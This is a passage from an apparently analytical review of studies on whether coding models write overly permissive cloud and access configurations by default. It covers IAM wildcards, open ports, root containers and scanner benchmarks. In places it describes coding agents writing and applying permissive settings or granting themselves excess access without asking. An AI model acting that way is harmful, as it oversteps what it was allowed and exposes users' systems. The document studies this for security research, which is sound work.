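# Do Coding Models Default Toward Permissive Configurations, and Why?

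## What is a permissive configuration, and what would show that a model defaults to one?

A permissive configuration is a setting that allows more access, exposes more to the network or enforces fewer checks than a task needs. It departs from least privilege, the principle that a program or person should get only the permissions the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that the principle is old but people rarely achieve it in practice.

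Language models now write many such settings. For example, when a developer asks for a place to store uploaded photographs, the model returns a file that creates the storage. The file also sets who can read the photographs, from which networks, and which protections are on, even if the developer mentioned none of this. A model's default is what it produces when the request says nothing about security or access.

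Much of this output is infrastructure as code, which means text files, such as Terraform scripts, from which a tool creates cloud resources automatically. A permissive setting in such a file takes effect as soon as someone applies it. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, makes this point about storage buckets and access roles, which take effect exactly as written. A coding agent can write a permissive setting, apply it and then work under it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents as systems that turn a task in ordinary language into tool calls over repositories, shells, package managers and network clients, often with more authority at the start than the task needs.

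### Five settings

An IAM (identity and access management) policy states who may perform which actions on which cloud resources. Developers can list each action or use a wildcard. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) sorts wildcards by how much they cover. On Amazon's cloud, `dynamodb:Get*` covers every action of the DynamoDB database that begins with "Get", `s3:*` covers every action of the storage service S3, and a bare `*` covers every action of every service. In the resource field, a bare `*` covers everything in the account.

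A firewall rule sets which network addresses may reach which port. A rule that admits 0.0.0.0/0 to port 22, the usual port for remote login, admits every IPv4 address on the internet. A tighter rule would admit only an office's address range.

A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building one. If the Dockerfile has no USER line, the commands run as root, the account with full administrative rights (Docker, 2024). Adding a USER line that names an ordinary user makes them run as that user instead.

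Certificate verification confirms that the server on an encrypted connection is the one it claims to be. Setting `verify=False` in Python's widely used `requests` library turns this check off. The traffic is still encrypted, but an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the server.

Row-level security (RLS) is a PostgreSQL feature that controls which rows of a table each user may see or change. It matters most where browsers query the database directly, as they do on Supabase, a hosting platform built on PostgreSQL. Supabase's checker has a rule, *RLS Disabled in Public*, that rates a table without RLS as an error, because anyone with the project's web address can read, change or delete its rows.

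### Left out or written in

The container and the database table are permissive by omission. The model leaves out a protective setting, so the platform's looser default applies. The firewall rule, the wildcard and `verify=False` are permissive by explicit setting, because the model writes a line that opens access or turns a check off. Amazon's IAM denies access unless a rule allows it, so leaving out a setting can't produce `s3:*`.

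A configuration can be permissive because a setting was left out or because someone explicitly chose a permissive value. Datadog, a monitoring company that publishes scanner rules, has one rule for a Dockerfile with no USER line and another for a Dockerfile whose last USER line names root. Both containers run as root. Database access can also be opened either way. By default, a PostgreSQL table has no row policies, so anyone with ordinary privileges on the table can reach every row, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Once somebody enables row security, PostgreSQL denies all rows until a policy allows some. A model can then reopen the table with a policy whose condition is `true`. Supabase's *Row Level Security* warns that such a policy, written for signed-out visitors, lets all of them read every row that their role can otherwise reach. The same guide appropriately uses one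 for a public announcements feed, so an explicitly open policy is excessive only if the data was not meant to be public.

Whether an omission is permissive depends on the platform and the date. Supabase used to give its web-facing roles, including the role for signed-out visitors, full privileges on each new table in the default schema, so a bare `create table` statement made the table reachable through the public API. Supabase (2026) announced that new projects would start without these automatic grants from 30 May 2026, and that existing projects would follow on 30 October. The company said it made the change because agents and scripts now create tables without a human reading the change. The same SQL from the same model would therefore have exposed a table in a new project created in January, but not in one created in July.

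This is one reason to look for separate causes. A model may omit a secure setting because it lacks information about the platform's default, because the examples in its training data were short, or because it tends to return the fewest lines that run. With `verify=False`, the model had to add code to turn off a protection that was already on. It more likely did so because it was imitating public code that does the same, or because its training rewarded whatever runs. Such training can favour an open firewall rule, which never blocks the user's first test, over a narrow rule, which does if its address range is wrong.

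A platform can also fix omissions without changing any model, as Supabase did, but it has much less control over settings that a model writes deliberately. Under Supabase's new arrangement, a request to an ungranted table fails with an error message that includes the exact GRANT statement needed to fix it, partly so that agents can correct themselves. If an agent pastes in that statement without asking who needs access, it turns an omission into an explicit setting.

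### When one policy is looser than another

Two policies, A and B, can be compared exactly by treating each as the set of requests it allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) translates the policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether either policy allows a request that the other does not. If neither does, the policies are equivalent. If only A does, A is strictly more permissive. If both do, the policies are incomparable. The solver can also count the requests that only A or only B allows, which measures how much the policies differ. The paper uses this method to check policies written by GPT-4 against reference policies.

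A comparison with another policy does not yet say whether a policy grants too much for its task. For that, let R be the set of permissions the task requires and G the set the policy grants. The excess is whatever lies in G but not in R, which is how Yeboah-Duako and Datta compute it. Two ratios then describe the fit:

- sufficiency = |G ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the needed permissions that the policy grants;
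- tightness = |G ∩ R| / |G|, the share of the granted permissions that the task needs.

Suppose a function reads photographs from a storage bucket and writes resized copies back. It needs two actions, `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject`. The wildcard `s3:*` grants 106 actions, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta.

| Policy grants | Sufficiency | Tightness | Compared with what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
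| GetObject, PutObject | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | equivalent |
| `s3:*` | 2/2 = 100% | 2/106 ≈ 1.9% | strictly more permissive, 104 actions in excess |
| GetObject | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% | strictly less permissive |
| GetObject, DeleteObject | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | incomparable |

The policy in the last row doesn't fit on a single scale from strict to loose. It breaks the function by preventing it from saving its copies, but also lets it delete photographs, which it never needs to do. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) found the same mix of errors in frontier models, which often left out file permissions that a terminal task required while granting others that it did not.

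Counting actions alone can also make a policy look tighter than it is. If a policy grants the two correct actions on all fifty buckets in an account, but the task needs only one bucket, tightness measured by actions is still 100%. Measured by pairs of action and bucket, the policy grants 100 and the task needs 2, so tightness is 2%. Sharing one policy among several programs has a similar effect. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task-management application in which five functions each need only one database permission but share a policy that grants six, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them.

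All of this requires knowing R, which takes work to find. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool reads the source code, finds each call to a cloud service and looks up the permission that the call requires. Small differences between calls matter, since fetching a file from S3 needs `s3:GetObject`, but fetching a numbered version of the same file needs `s3:GetObjectVersion`. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses experiments to check the permissions that instruction files for coding agents request. It removes one permission, runs the task again in a restricted environment and checks whether the functional tests still pass. If they do, the task as tested did not need the permission. This method depends on what the tests cover, because a function that writes to a backup store only when the main one fails could lose its permission to write to the backup and still pass every test.

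Even when R is known, there may be no single tightest grant available, because cloud providers offer access in fixed bundles. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, calls a grant sufficient if it covers every operation in the task, and looks for sufficient grants that have no smaller sufficient grant inside them. Reading project information from Google's BigQuery database has two such grants. One covers 286 operations and includes write access to BigQuery. The other is Google's read-only credential, but it covers 565 operations across many more services. Which is tighter depends on whether damage or leakage is the greater concern. Such ties affected 3.2% of the tasks that Xu built from Google's published tables and about 30% of those built from Microsoft Graph's. These rates describe the tables, not the work that agents actually do, but the ties still limit what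 a benchmark can fairly score. A model's choice is clearly excessive when a sufficient grant lies strictly inside it, as the two-action policy lies inside `s3:*`.

### What a scanner finding means

Few studies of model-written infrastructure work out R for each task. Most use a static scanner, a tool such as Checkov or Trivy that checks configuration files against security rules without running them. Scans are easy to run and repeat, but the rules cover much more than access. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on writing Terraform for Amazon's cloud. The three failed Checkov rules it singles out as dominant concerned storage buckets without event notifications (583 failures), buckets without a copy in a second region (534) and virtual networks without traffic logs (229). These features may be worth having, but leaving them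 out does not give anyone extra access.

A high count of scanner findings is evidence that files lack recommended features, but it is evidence of excess access only where the particular rule tests for it. In Shaw's larger scan, three scanners produced 38,803 findings on 1,196 model-written files. Networking and IAM together account for 7,403, about 19%. Another 27,111, about 70%, come from rules that do not map cleanly onto any standard security category. Some of those may also concern access, but the total does not show how many.

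### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The claim that models default to permissive settings may mean that models often write them, that models write them more often than people do, or that models write them even though they can write stricter ones. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a model could open the network in a third of its files and still do so less often than the average engineer.

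To show that models often write permissive settings by default, a study needs requests that state only the function, and a way to test whether the settings allow more than that function needs. The first condition is easy to miss. On reclassification, 52 of the 100 scenarios in Shaw's benchmark asked for an insecure state (an open login port, for example), 33 asked for a protective one, and only 15 specified neither. An early version of the paper had described the scenarios as stating function only. A model that opens a port on request is following an instruction, so Shaw draws no conclusion about unprompted defaults from this benchmark.

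Showing that models do worse than people requires comparing their files with human-written files of similar size, using the same scanner. In Shaw's human sample of 634 templates, findings fell from 4.51 per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. Model-written files declared about three resources for the simple tasks and about fifty for the complex ones, so a raw comparison would mostly have measured file size. After matching on size, every model configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The gap was widest for single-resource files, at 4.9 times, and was no longer statistically significant at twenty resources or more. But the human templates came from public repositories of production-style and reference infrastructure, and were not written in response to the same prompts. Published reference code may well have fewer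 findings than code written by a hurried engineer, in which case the ratio overstates the difference that matters to an employer.

Showing that a model could have written a tighter configuration requires giving it the same task with and without a mention of security. Vargas and colleagues did this at three levels: no security wording, general advice on encryption and public access, and a list of the exact scanner rules with the attributes each requires. Of Claude Opus 4's 134 configurations at each level, 4 passed Trivy at the first, 102 at the second and 124 at the third. The rise to 102 is the stronger evidence, because the final level supplied many of the answers. For WizardCoder-33B, a much older open model, the passes were 0, 1 and 1 out of 121. Its loose output may be the best it can do, and calling that output a "default" implies that it can write something tighter, which nobody has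 observed. Passing Trivy is also a limited standard. Even with the rules spelled out, only 31 of Claude Opus 4's 134 configurations passed Checkov.

Smaller changes in wording give weaker evidence. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) reports that when a request for infrastructure code included the word "secure", the share of answers with insecure code and no warning fell from 75% to 44% for ChatGPT and from 56% to 34% for Gemini. But the share of secure code rose only from 7% to at most 19%, so much of the improvement came from warnings attached to code that was still insecure. A study that counts only unflagged problems would overstate the models' ability.

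Recognising a tight grant is also easier than writing one. When Xu offered six frontier models lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones, they picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Someone else had already worked out which grants were sufficient, which a model writing a policy from scratch must do for itself. A fair test of the ability claim would have the model write the policy and then run the program under it. The Terraform check that Vargas and colleagues applied before scanning shows only that a file is well formed, and a well-formed policy can still stop the application from working.

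## What do models write when nobody mentions security?

When a request for cloud infrastructure describes only what the system should do, models usually leave out protections that security scanners look for. Several models add most of those protections when the request names them. It is much less clear how often models also grant access that the task does not need, because most of the rules behind the published counts check for other problems.

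### The same tasks with more or less security wording

Vargas and colleagues compared security wording using 17 tasks from IaC-Eval, a public collection of 458 requests to write Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. The tasks cover storage buckets, encryption keys and virtual networks. The researchers kept only tasks that six language models all classified as relevant to security.

Each of the seven models answered every task five times under each of six prompts, producing 3,570 files in total. The prompts combined the three levels of wording with two formats, one giving only the task and the other adding an example configuration that followed security rules. The security results cover only the 2,132 files that passed Terraform's check that a file is well formed. A file passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or higher. It passed Checkov only if it broke none of the rules that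 applied to it.

The table gives the number of files that passed Trivy at each level.

| Model | No security wording | General advice | Exact rules listed | Files compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 | 141 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 82 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 121 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
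| Magicoder-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the prompt didn't mention security, the three commercial models at the top of the table produced a total of eleven passing files. General advice on encryption and public access raised that to 231. The shares are approximate because the number of valid files changed with the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 150 valid files at the first level but only 106 at the third, so the detailed instructions improved the valid files but also led the model to write more invalid ones. The conference version of Vargas and colleagues' paper lists the identifier for "Claude Opus 4" as `claude-opus-4-5`, so the first row probably describes the later Claude Opus 4.5.

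The general advice specified which protections to add, but not how to write them in Terraform. The commercial models could write them anyway, so they didn't lack the ability when they left the same protections out of nearly every file after prompts that didn't mention security. This is good evidence that their unprompted output is looser, by Trivy's standard, than what they can write. The added protections may not all have suited their tasks, however. For example, blocking public access to a bucket that serves a public website would pass Trivy's check but take the website offline.

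GPT-5.4 fell from 51 to 24 with the more detailed prompt. Vargas and colleagues trace the fall to log storage encrypted with its own managed key, which the prompt encouraged the model to add. The resulting files contained references between resources that Trivy could not resolve, so it scored them lower. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 passed 20 of 24 files on three simple storage tasks but almost none on the encryption-key and network tasks. The drop therefore reflects the model's difficulty with complicated files, and perhaps the scanner's difficulty in reading them, more than a shift toward open access.

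Showing the models a secure example changed the number of passes by only one to four when the level of wording stayed the same, whereas a few words of advice about encryption and public access changed dozens of files. The commercial models copied the example's layout but not its protections. Because that layout declared variables without giving them values, 37 to 52 fewer files per model could produce a deployment plan.

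The small open models barely responded to changes in the prompt's wording, though the results for CodeLlama and Magicoder are weak evidence because both wrote few valid files. CodeLlama also hit its length limit in 32.7% of its answers, so many of its files stopped partway through.

### What happened when models saw the scanner's report

Vargas and colleagues then gave each faulty file's scanner output to the model that had written the file and had it rewrite the file. GPT-5.4 had struggled when given a long list of rules, but with this feedback on its own mistakes it went from 77 Trivy passes among 435 valid files (18%) to 218 among 355 (61%).

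WizardCoder-33B changed even more, from 2 passes among 397 valid files (0.5%) to 72 among 171 (42.1%). It could therefore sometimes write a more secure file than its first answer. A report naming the faulty resource was sometimes enough to make it do so, although general wording had not been. The improvement is smaller than the pass rates suggest, because only 171 valid corrections came back for the 397 original files. About 18% of the originals ended up both valid and clean by Trivy's standard.

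For two models the Trivy pass rate fell after correction, from 56.8% to 49.7% for Claude Opus 4 and from 42.9% to 39.0% for Gemini. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to excluding files from the second round that had already passed both scanners, 60 of them in Gemini's case. That explanation does not fit their other figures. Only about two of Gemini's 401 original files had passed Checkov, so no more than about two can have passed both. More likely, some corrections aimed at one scanner's complaints made a sound file invalid or removed a setting that Trivy had accepted.

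The problems Checkov flagged were harder to fix. After correction, 20.8% of Claude's files passed its checks, compared with 10.0% of Gemini's and 2.8% of GPT-5.4's. Many of its rules require an additional resource, such as a key or a log store, which the model must then connect correctly to the rest of the file.

### Asking for "secure code" does less than naming a protection

A developer who thinks of security may only add "make it secure" to the request. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, tested coding requests with and without security guidance. The main test used 730 requests with no security terms, and IOActive's own automated detectors scored the answers. A follow-up gave nine models the requests at six levels of security guidance, starting with none.

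Adding "write secure code" raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 55.9% to 61.7% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 55.3% to 59.1%, but lowered the scores of the other seven models by 1.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Longer guidance with examples of secure and insecure code worked better for most of them. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, scored 54.1% without guidance, 51.1% with the short instruction and 59.0% with the examples. No model gained as much as seven points from any level of guidance, whereas general advice in the Terraform experiment changed Claude's Trivy result by about 73 points.

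Part of the difference comes from how well the advice matched the test. Vargas and colleagues advised the models on encryption and public access, gave them tasks where both mattered, and ran a scanner that checks for both. IOActive's requests covered 219 kinds of vulnerability, and its published scores for each level of guidance are averages over all of them, which could hide a large effect on storage buckets. The smaller benchmark *Can Language Models Generate Secure Terraform Code?* supports Vargas and colleagues' result, but only for storage. It tested six models on four storage tasks, and compliance rose as the prompts became more specific, although no model complied fully.

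The word "secure" alone also did little in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*. These requests were harder to answer safely because the researchers had built all 89 of them from insecure patterns found in public scripts. A request could ask for passwords protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm, so a model had to overrule part of the request to produce secure code. The result provides little evidence about defaults, but as with the other results, the general instruction left the model to work out which setting was wrong.

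Shaw found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. On simple tasks, scanner findings per resource fell by 13.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons in the study. Telling the model in the prompt to reason step by step changed almost nothing. The model hardly used the thinking mode on these tasks, spending a median of 29 tokens (pieces of words) on reasoning and 886 on the answer. Shaw suggests that it may treat writing a configuration file as recall rather than problem-solving. If so, the protections in the file depend mostly on what the model recalls first, which would also explain why naming a protection in the prompt has such a strong effect.

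The software around a model can change its defaults. In Flood's study, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when the researchers called it directly and 78.7% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding application. Adding security instructions to Codex raised the score to 83.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% directly and 63.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The developer's request was the same with and without the application, so people who use the application get a different default from those who call the model directly. The study does not separate the effect of the applications' built-in instructions from that of their other features, such as the ability to inspect and revise a file, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

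A single model can answer the same request differently each time. Flood ran 20 models five times each at a setting that lets wording vary freely. In 13.8% of the individual tests, the answer got full marks in one run and none in another. For a request that involved reading XML, a text format for structured data, some answers set `resolve_entities=False` and `no_network=True`, which stop the program from loading outside content, and others omitted both. A model's default is therefore better described as a rate than as a single choice, and a study that takes one answer per request can easily misjudge a particular case.

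### How many rules do ordinary requests break?

Two studies count failures across many more tasks. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (2026), Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric gave all 458 IaC-Eval requests to eleven models. Five were from OpenAI's smaller "mini" line and six were open models. Each prompt included three example answers, and a model had up to five attempts to produce a well-formed file. The final files typically broke about five to fifteen of Checkov's default rules.

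The severity ratings make that result less alarming. Checkov rated none of the failures critical. Hase and colleagues put the share rated low or informational at roughly 70%, while the counts in their tables give 72% to 77%, depending on the model. Each model had between 159 and 348 high-severity failures, less than one per request.

Which model looks worse also depends on whether we count all failures or only the high-severity ones. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, from November 2025, broke 3,440 rules in total, about 13% more than the 3,056 of GPT-4o-mini, from August 2024. But it had 253 high-severity failures, 27% fewer than the older model's 348.

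IOActive reports worse results. Flood's main test covered 27 models and coding applications and produced 19,710 answers. The detectors found a vulnerability in 396 of 405 Dockerfiles (97.8%) and in 310 of 432 Terraform files (71.8%). Flood also found vulnerabilities in 57.5% of cases involving deployment infrastructure (containers, build-and-release pipelines and serverless functions), compared with 5.7% for development infrastructure, such as message queues and the gateways that route requests between services. Flood attributes the gap to training data but did not test this explanation.

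These rates cover fewer situations than the sample sizes suggest. The 405 Dockerfiles came from giving 27 systems the same 15 requests, and the Terraform files came from 16 requests. If one request called for something that a detector always flags, it would add 27 files to the vulnerable count. The tenfold difference between the two kinds of infrastructure is also reliable only if the detectors are equally good at finding faults in both. If they recognise few faults in message queues, the same gap could appear even if models wrote both kinds of file equally well.

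IOActive built its requests around known vulnerabilities, and Vargas and colleagues selected tasks for their security relevance. Both choices make sense for a security test, but they mean that neither study's failure rate is the rate a developer would see in ordinary work, much of which would involve no sensitive settings.

### How much of this is excess access?

The most frequent Checkov failures in the Terraform experiment were for missing notifications, backup copies and traffic logs, none of which opens access. A single failure is enough to fail Checkov, so a completely private bucket fails if it lacks a notification its owner doesn't need. The 103 Claude files that failed Checkov even with the rules spelled out therefore did not necessarily define open systems.

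Trivy's results are closer to the question, because the pass mark ignores low-severity findings and the general advice included blocking public access. But they still count permissive settings together with other omissions. On the hardest task, a virtual network with two subnets and routing tables, Claude passed 3 of 8 files at the detailed level. The models kept omitting traffic logs and restrictions on the network's default security group, the set of firewall rules that Amazon applies when nobody chooses another. Of these two omissions, only the missing restrictions make the configuration more permissive, because they leave more traffic allowed. Yet a file that lacks only the logs gets the same result as a file that lacks only the restrictions.

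A missing line may also have no effect on access. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage buckets by default, so a new bucket is closed to the public even if its Terraform file omits the setting. A scanner that looks for the setting in the file will still report it missing. Including it is good practice because it guards against a later change. But some of the rise from 4 passes to 102 may come from models writing out settings that the platform would have applied anyway. Only the findings for each rule could show how much.

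The same distinction applies to IOActive's categories. Missing rate limiting, which affected 98.8% of 81 answers, means that a client may send requests as often as it likes. This is an absent safeguard, but it doesn't give access to anyone who lacked it before. Missing certificate pinning, which affected 82.2% of 135 answers, differs from disabled certificate verification. Pinning restricts an app to certificates chosen in advance, on top of the usual check, so an app without pinning can still verify every server it connects to.

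Other IOActive categories do describe something open or switched off. Answers exposed internal performance data from Prometheus, a monitoring system, in 92.6% of 27 cases. They bypassed Apple's rule that apps must use secure connections in 75.9% of 54 cases, and set up gRPC, a system for calls between programs, without encryption in 48.1% of 27. On two Terraform requests for cloud databases, 49 of 54 files had a fault, and Flood lists internet-reachable databases, weak credentials and disabled encryption as the frequent faults. These figures measure permissive configuration more closely than the Checkov totals do, but each rests on one or two requests, and the database figure doesn't show how many of the 49 files left a database open to the internet. The Dockerfile rate is unclear in the same way, since it could consist mostly of containers that run as root or mostly of files that lack some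 recommended feature.

File size distorts the totals further. Hase and colleagues found that models that wrote more resources broke more rules, and that newer models tended to add resources that the reference answers did not contain. Each extra bucket, for example, can be flagged for lacking a notification. In Shaw's scan, Claude Opus 4.6 had the most critical and high-severity findings of any configuration tested, 573, while Microsoft's small model Phi-3 had none. But Phi-3 had written almost no readable infrastructure, and its rate of findings per resource was the highest in the study.

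A similar effect may explain IOActive's ranking, which puts StarCoder2, a small open model, above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when all three work without a coding application. Flood concludes that size and reasoning ability have little to do with security. But the score measures only whether the detectors found a fault, not whether the code works. A short or incomplete answer has fewer places for a fault to appear, so the ranking cannot distinguish careful models from those that wrote less.

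Scanners also report problems that are not there. *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection* (Bari, 2026) tested three scanners on Terraform repositories with known faults. Checkov found 88% of the faults, but only 39% of its reports matched one. tfsec, which is now part of Trivy, found 93% of the faults, and 49% of its reports matched one. Bari defined the faults using the database behind tfsec's rules, which probably favours tfsec, and some unmatched reports may describe real problems outside the chosen categories. Even so, a scanner finding is a reason to check a line but weak evidence that the line is dangerous. False reports distort a comparison between two prompts less, because the same scanner checks both sets of files.

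IOActive's numbers need more caution than the others. The company sells security reviews, and its report recommends expert review of AI-written infrastructure. The report's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the average security score as 58.9%, 59.8% and 58.1% in different places, and the share of Rust code that is vulnerable as both 15.2% and 39.0%. IOActive's summary, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026), rounds the average score to 59%. These problems don't overturn a result as lopsided as 396 faulty Dockerfiles out of 405, but differences of a few points between models or prompts may not mean much.

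Shaw's benchmark comes closest to comparing human work with what models write without security instructions, but the evidence is thin. The tasks that asked for an insecure state produced 73.2% of all findings on simple files. On the 15 tasks that specified no security state, the models' files had 4.01 times as many findings per resource as human files of similar size. An independent auditor who sorted the same tasks by different rules found only 10 that specified no security state, and the ratio on those was 2.50. Both ratios are well above the human level, but reclassifying a few tasks changed the estimate by more than a third.

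None of these studies publishes separate rates for wildcard policies, open login ports or disabled certificate checks. Vargas and colleagues report counts for their three most frequent Checkov failures, and Hase and colleagues leave analysis of individual rules to later work. Shaw gives only broad categories, and names open inbound rules and over-broad roles as the dominant faults but doesn't say how many findings involve each.

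Bari sorts Terraform faults into eight categories by rule number. Four of the categories concern exposure: public storage, over-broad IAM policies, firewall rules that allow inbound traffic from anywhere, and over-broad outbound rules. Trivy uses the same numbering, and Vargas and colleagues have released their evaluation files, so someone could recount the jump from 4 passes to 102 using only the exposure rules. That would show how much of the jump came from restricting access.

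A recount would still cover only models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The newest model in the Terraform experiment is GPT-5.4, IOActive's test adds Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models Hase and colleagues used date from December 2025. A recount would also show little about wildcards, because the 17 tasks cover storage, encryption keys and networks, and none is mainly about writing an IAM policy.

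## Do models grant too much when asked to write an access policy?

Researchers can compare the permissions a model grants in an access policy with those the task needs, without using a scanner. In such tests, models do grant too much, but they also leave out permissions the task needs, often in the same policy. In a test on a real cloud application, Claude Opus 4.6 granted somewhat fewer actions in total than the application's own developers had.

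### Too broad and too narrow at once

In an early test from March 2025, Vatsa and colleagues had GPT-4 recreate 47 reference policies for Amazon's cloud from a software engineer's descriptions, two for each policy. The loose version was in ordinary English, such as a statement that Alice may read objects in the public bucket. The structured version named the user, the operation and the bucket path in a fixed form resembling a database query.

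Given the loose descriptions, GPT-4 mostly wrote policies that allowed some requests the reference policy refused and refused some that it allowed. The researchers read these policies, judged them too broad and blamed the imprecise descriptions. With the structured descriptions, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases. When the prompt listed the exact requests to allow and deny, its policies handled an average of 83.8% of the requests correctly across 100 such lists.

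An incomparable policy allows some requests that the reference policy denies and denies others that it allows, so these results include policies that are too narrow in some places as well as too broad in others. The reference policies are also a weak standard, because forty of them came from Amazon user forums, where people had posted them to get feedback or to find out why they weren't working. A match with one of these shows that GPT-4 understood the description, but not that its policy granted only the access needed.

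In AuthBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, the model has to work out the permissions for itself. For each of 120 realistic terminal tasks, it receives the task instruction and the terminal environment, and writes a policy stating which files an agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds.

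Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often left out permissions that some step of the task needed while also granting access that the task never used or that exposed sensitive files. Differences in caution alone would not explain this, because strict models would then omit permissions and lenient ones would grant too many.

Suppose the task is to run a project's tests and save a report. The tests need to write to a temporary folder, which the instruction doesn't mention. A model might write a policy that omits this folder but lets the agent read the user's whole home directory, including the keys for logging in to other machines. Telling the model to be more careful, or less careful, can't be relied on to fix both errors, because a stricter policy would still omit the folder and a looser one would still expose the keys.

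More reasoning before the answer did not fix the problem either, but made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that tended to break the task. Only some of the tested models were therefore permissive by default.

Yan and colleagues blame asking for the whole policy at once, because the model must then find every necessary permission while rejecting every unnecessary one. In their alternative, Sufficiency-Tightness Decomposition, the model first simulates the task step by step and writes a policy meant to cover everything the task might touch. It then checks whether the task justifies each permission and whether the permission exposes something sensitive. In the testing example, the simulation should identify the temporary folder, and the check should remove the home directory from the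 policy.

For models that leaned toward tight policies, this method raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by 15.8% in the best case. It also made attacks less successful against every model tested. The models improved without any new training, so some of their errors came from how they produced the policy. Extra computation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since more reasoning alone had not helped.

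### Policies for cloud applications

The best measurements of excess permissions in IAM policies come from Amazon. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that writes a policy from an application's source code, comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, among others. They used ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. To find the permissions that an application required, they started from a working policy and removed actions until removing any more would make the application fail.

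They then gave Claude the source code and asked for a policy that would allow the application to run. They did not ask for least privilege, so the answers show how many actions Claude grants by default. The figures below are averages, and those for Claude combine several prompts that differed in their advice about naming resources and in how much other material they included.

| Source of the policy | Sufficiency (actions) | Tightness (actions) | Actions granted, relative to the minimum |
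|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96–97% | 69–70% | about 1.45 times |
| Amazon's new tool | 97% | 27–51% | 2.2 to 4.4 times |
| iamfast, an older tool | 76% | 93% | 0.8 times |
| Best set of Amazon's ready-made policies | 100% | 14% | 51 times |

About 30% of the actions that Claude granted were unnecessary. That excess is small next to what a developer grants by attaching Amazon's ready-made policies, which cover many common uses at once. The 51-fold figure even assumes that the developer picks the best possible combination of those policies. Filieri and colleagues found that Claude's policies were tighter than those from the tool they were presenting, a result that is more credible because they work for Amazon, built the tool themselves and had little reason to favour Claude. However, the applications were small and AI-generated, which may have made them easy for a model to analyse.

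A policy can contain 97% of the required actions and still be useless, because one missing action may stop the application. One of the ten applications failed in almost every run because Claude left out `kms:GenerateDataKey`, the permission to create an encryption key. The need for such a permission may not be visible in the code. For example, when an application uploads a file to an encrypted bucket, the storage service requests the key on the application's behalf.

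These figures count only actions, but the results from different prompts suggest how Claude handled resources. When the prompt gave no advice about resources, Claude sometimes wrote a placeholder such as `${BucketName}` where it didn't know the name, and only 25% of the policies worked. When the researchers told it to fill in the placeholders and use a wildcard where it didn't know the value, 90% worked. Adding unrelated project files to the prompt lowered these rates to 19% and 83%.

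This is evidence against the idea that Claude simply grants broad access by default. On its own, Claude often tried to name a particular resource and produced a policy too specific to run. Wildcards became common only after the researchers suggested them. A developer whose application has just failed may make the same suggestion and get a looser policy.

Filieri and colleagues also tested twelve components of an open-source chatbot built on Amazon's cloud. They replaced the developers' policy for one component at a time, ran the live application and looked for access errors. With the wildcard advice, Claude's policies worked in 56 of 60 trials. Across the twelve components, its typical policies allowed a total of 814 actions, compared with 937 for the developers' policies. Without the advice, Claude's total was 420, but its policies worked in only 20 of 60 trials.

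Claude granted fewer actions than the developers for nine of the twelve components, but where it granted more, the excess could be large. For the component that sets up a workspace in the Aurora database, the developers granted 22 actions, while Claude typically granted 12 without the wildcard advice and 186 with it. Filieri and colleagues trace Claude's larger policies to wildcards that cover a whole service, such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which grants 148 actions. The advice was about unknown values, but Claude seems to have applied it to actions as well.

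The failures again included policies that were too narrow. One component had to read a stored setting, and Claude limited access to settings whose names contained "ConfigParameter". The name that Amazon's deployment software had generated for the setting did not match.

The comparison with developers has limits. The developers' policies may cover features that the test never used, in which case some of the permissions that seemed excessive were necessary. A single chatbot is also weak evidence about developers in general. *Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications*, Sherman's project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared model-written and developer-written policies across several kinds of application, but the published abstract gives no rates for either.

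### Handing access to other agents

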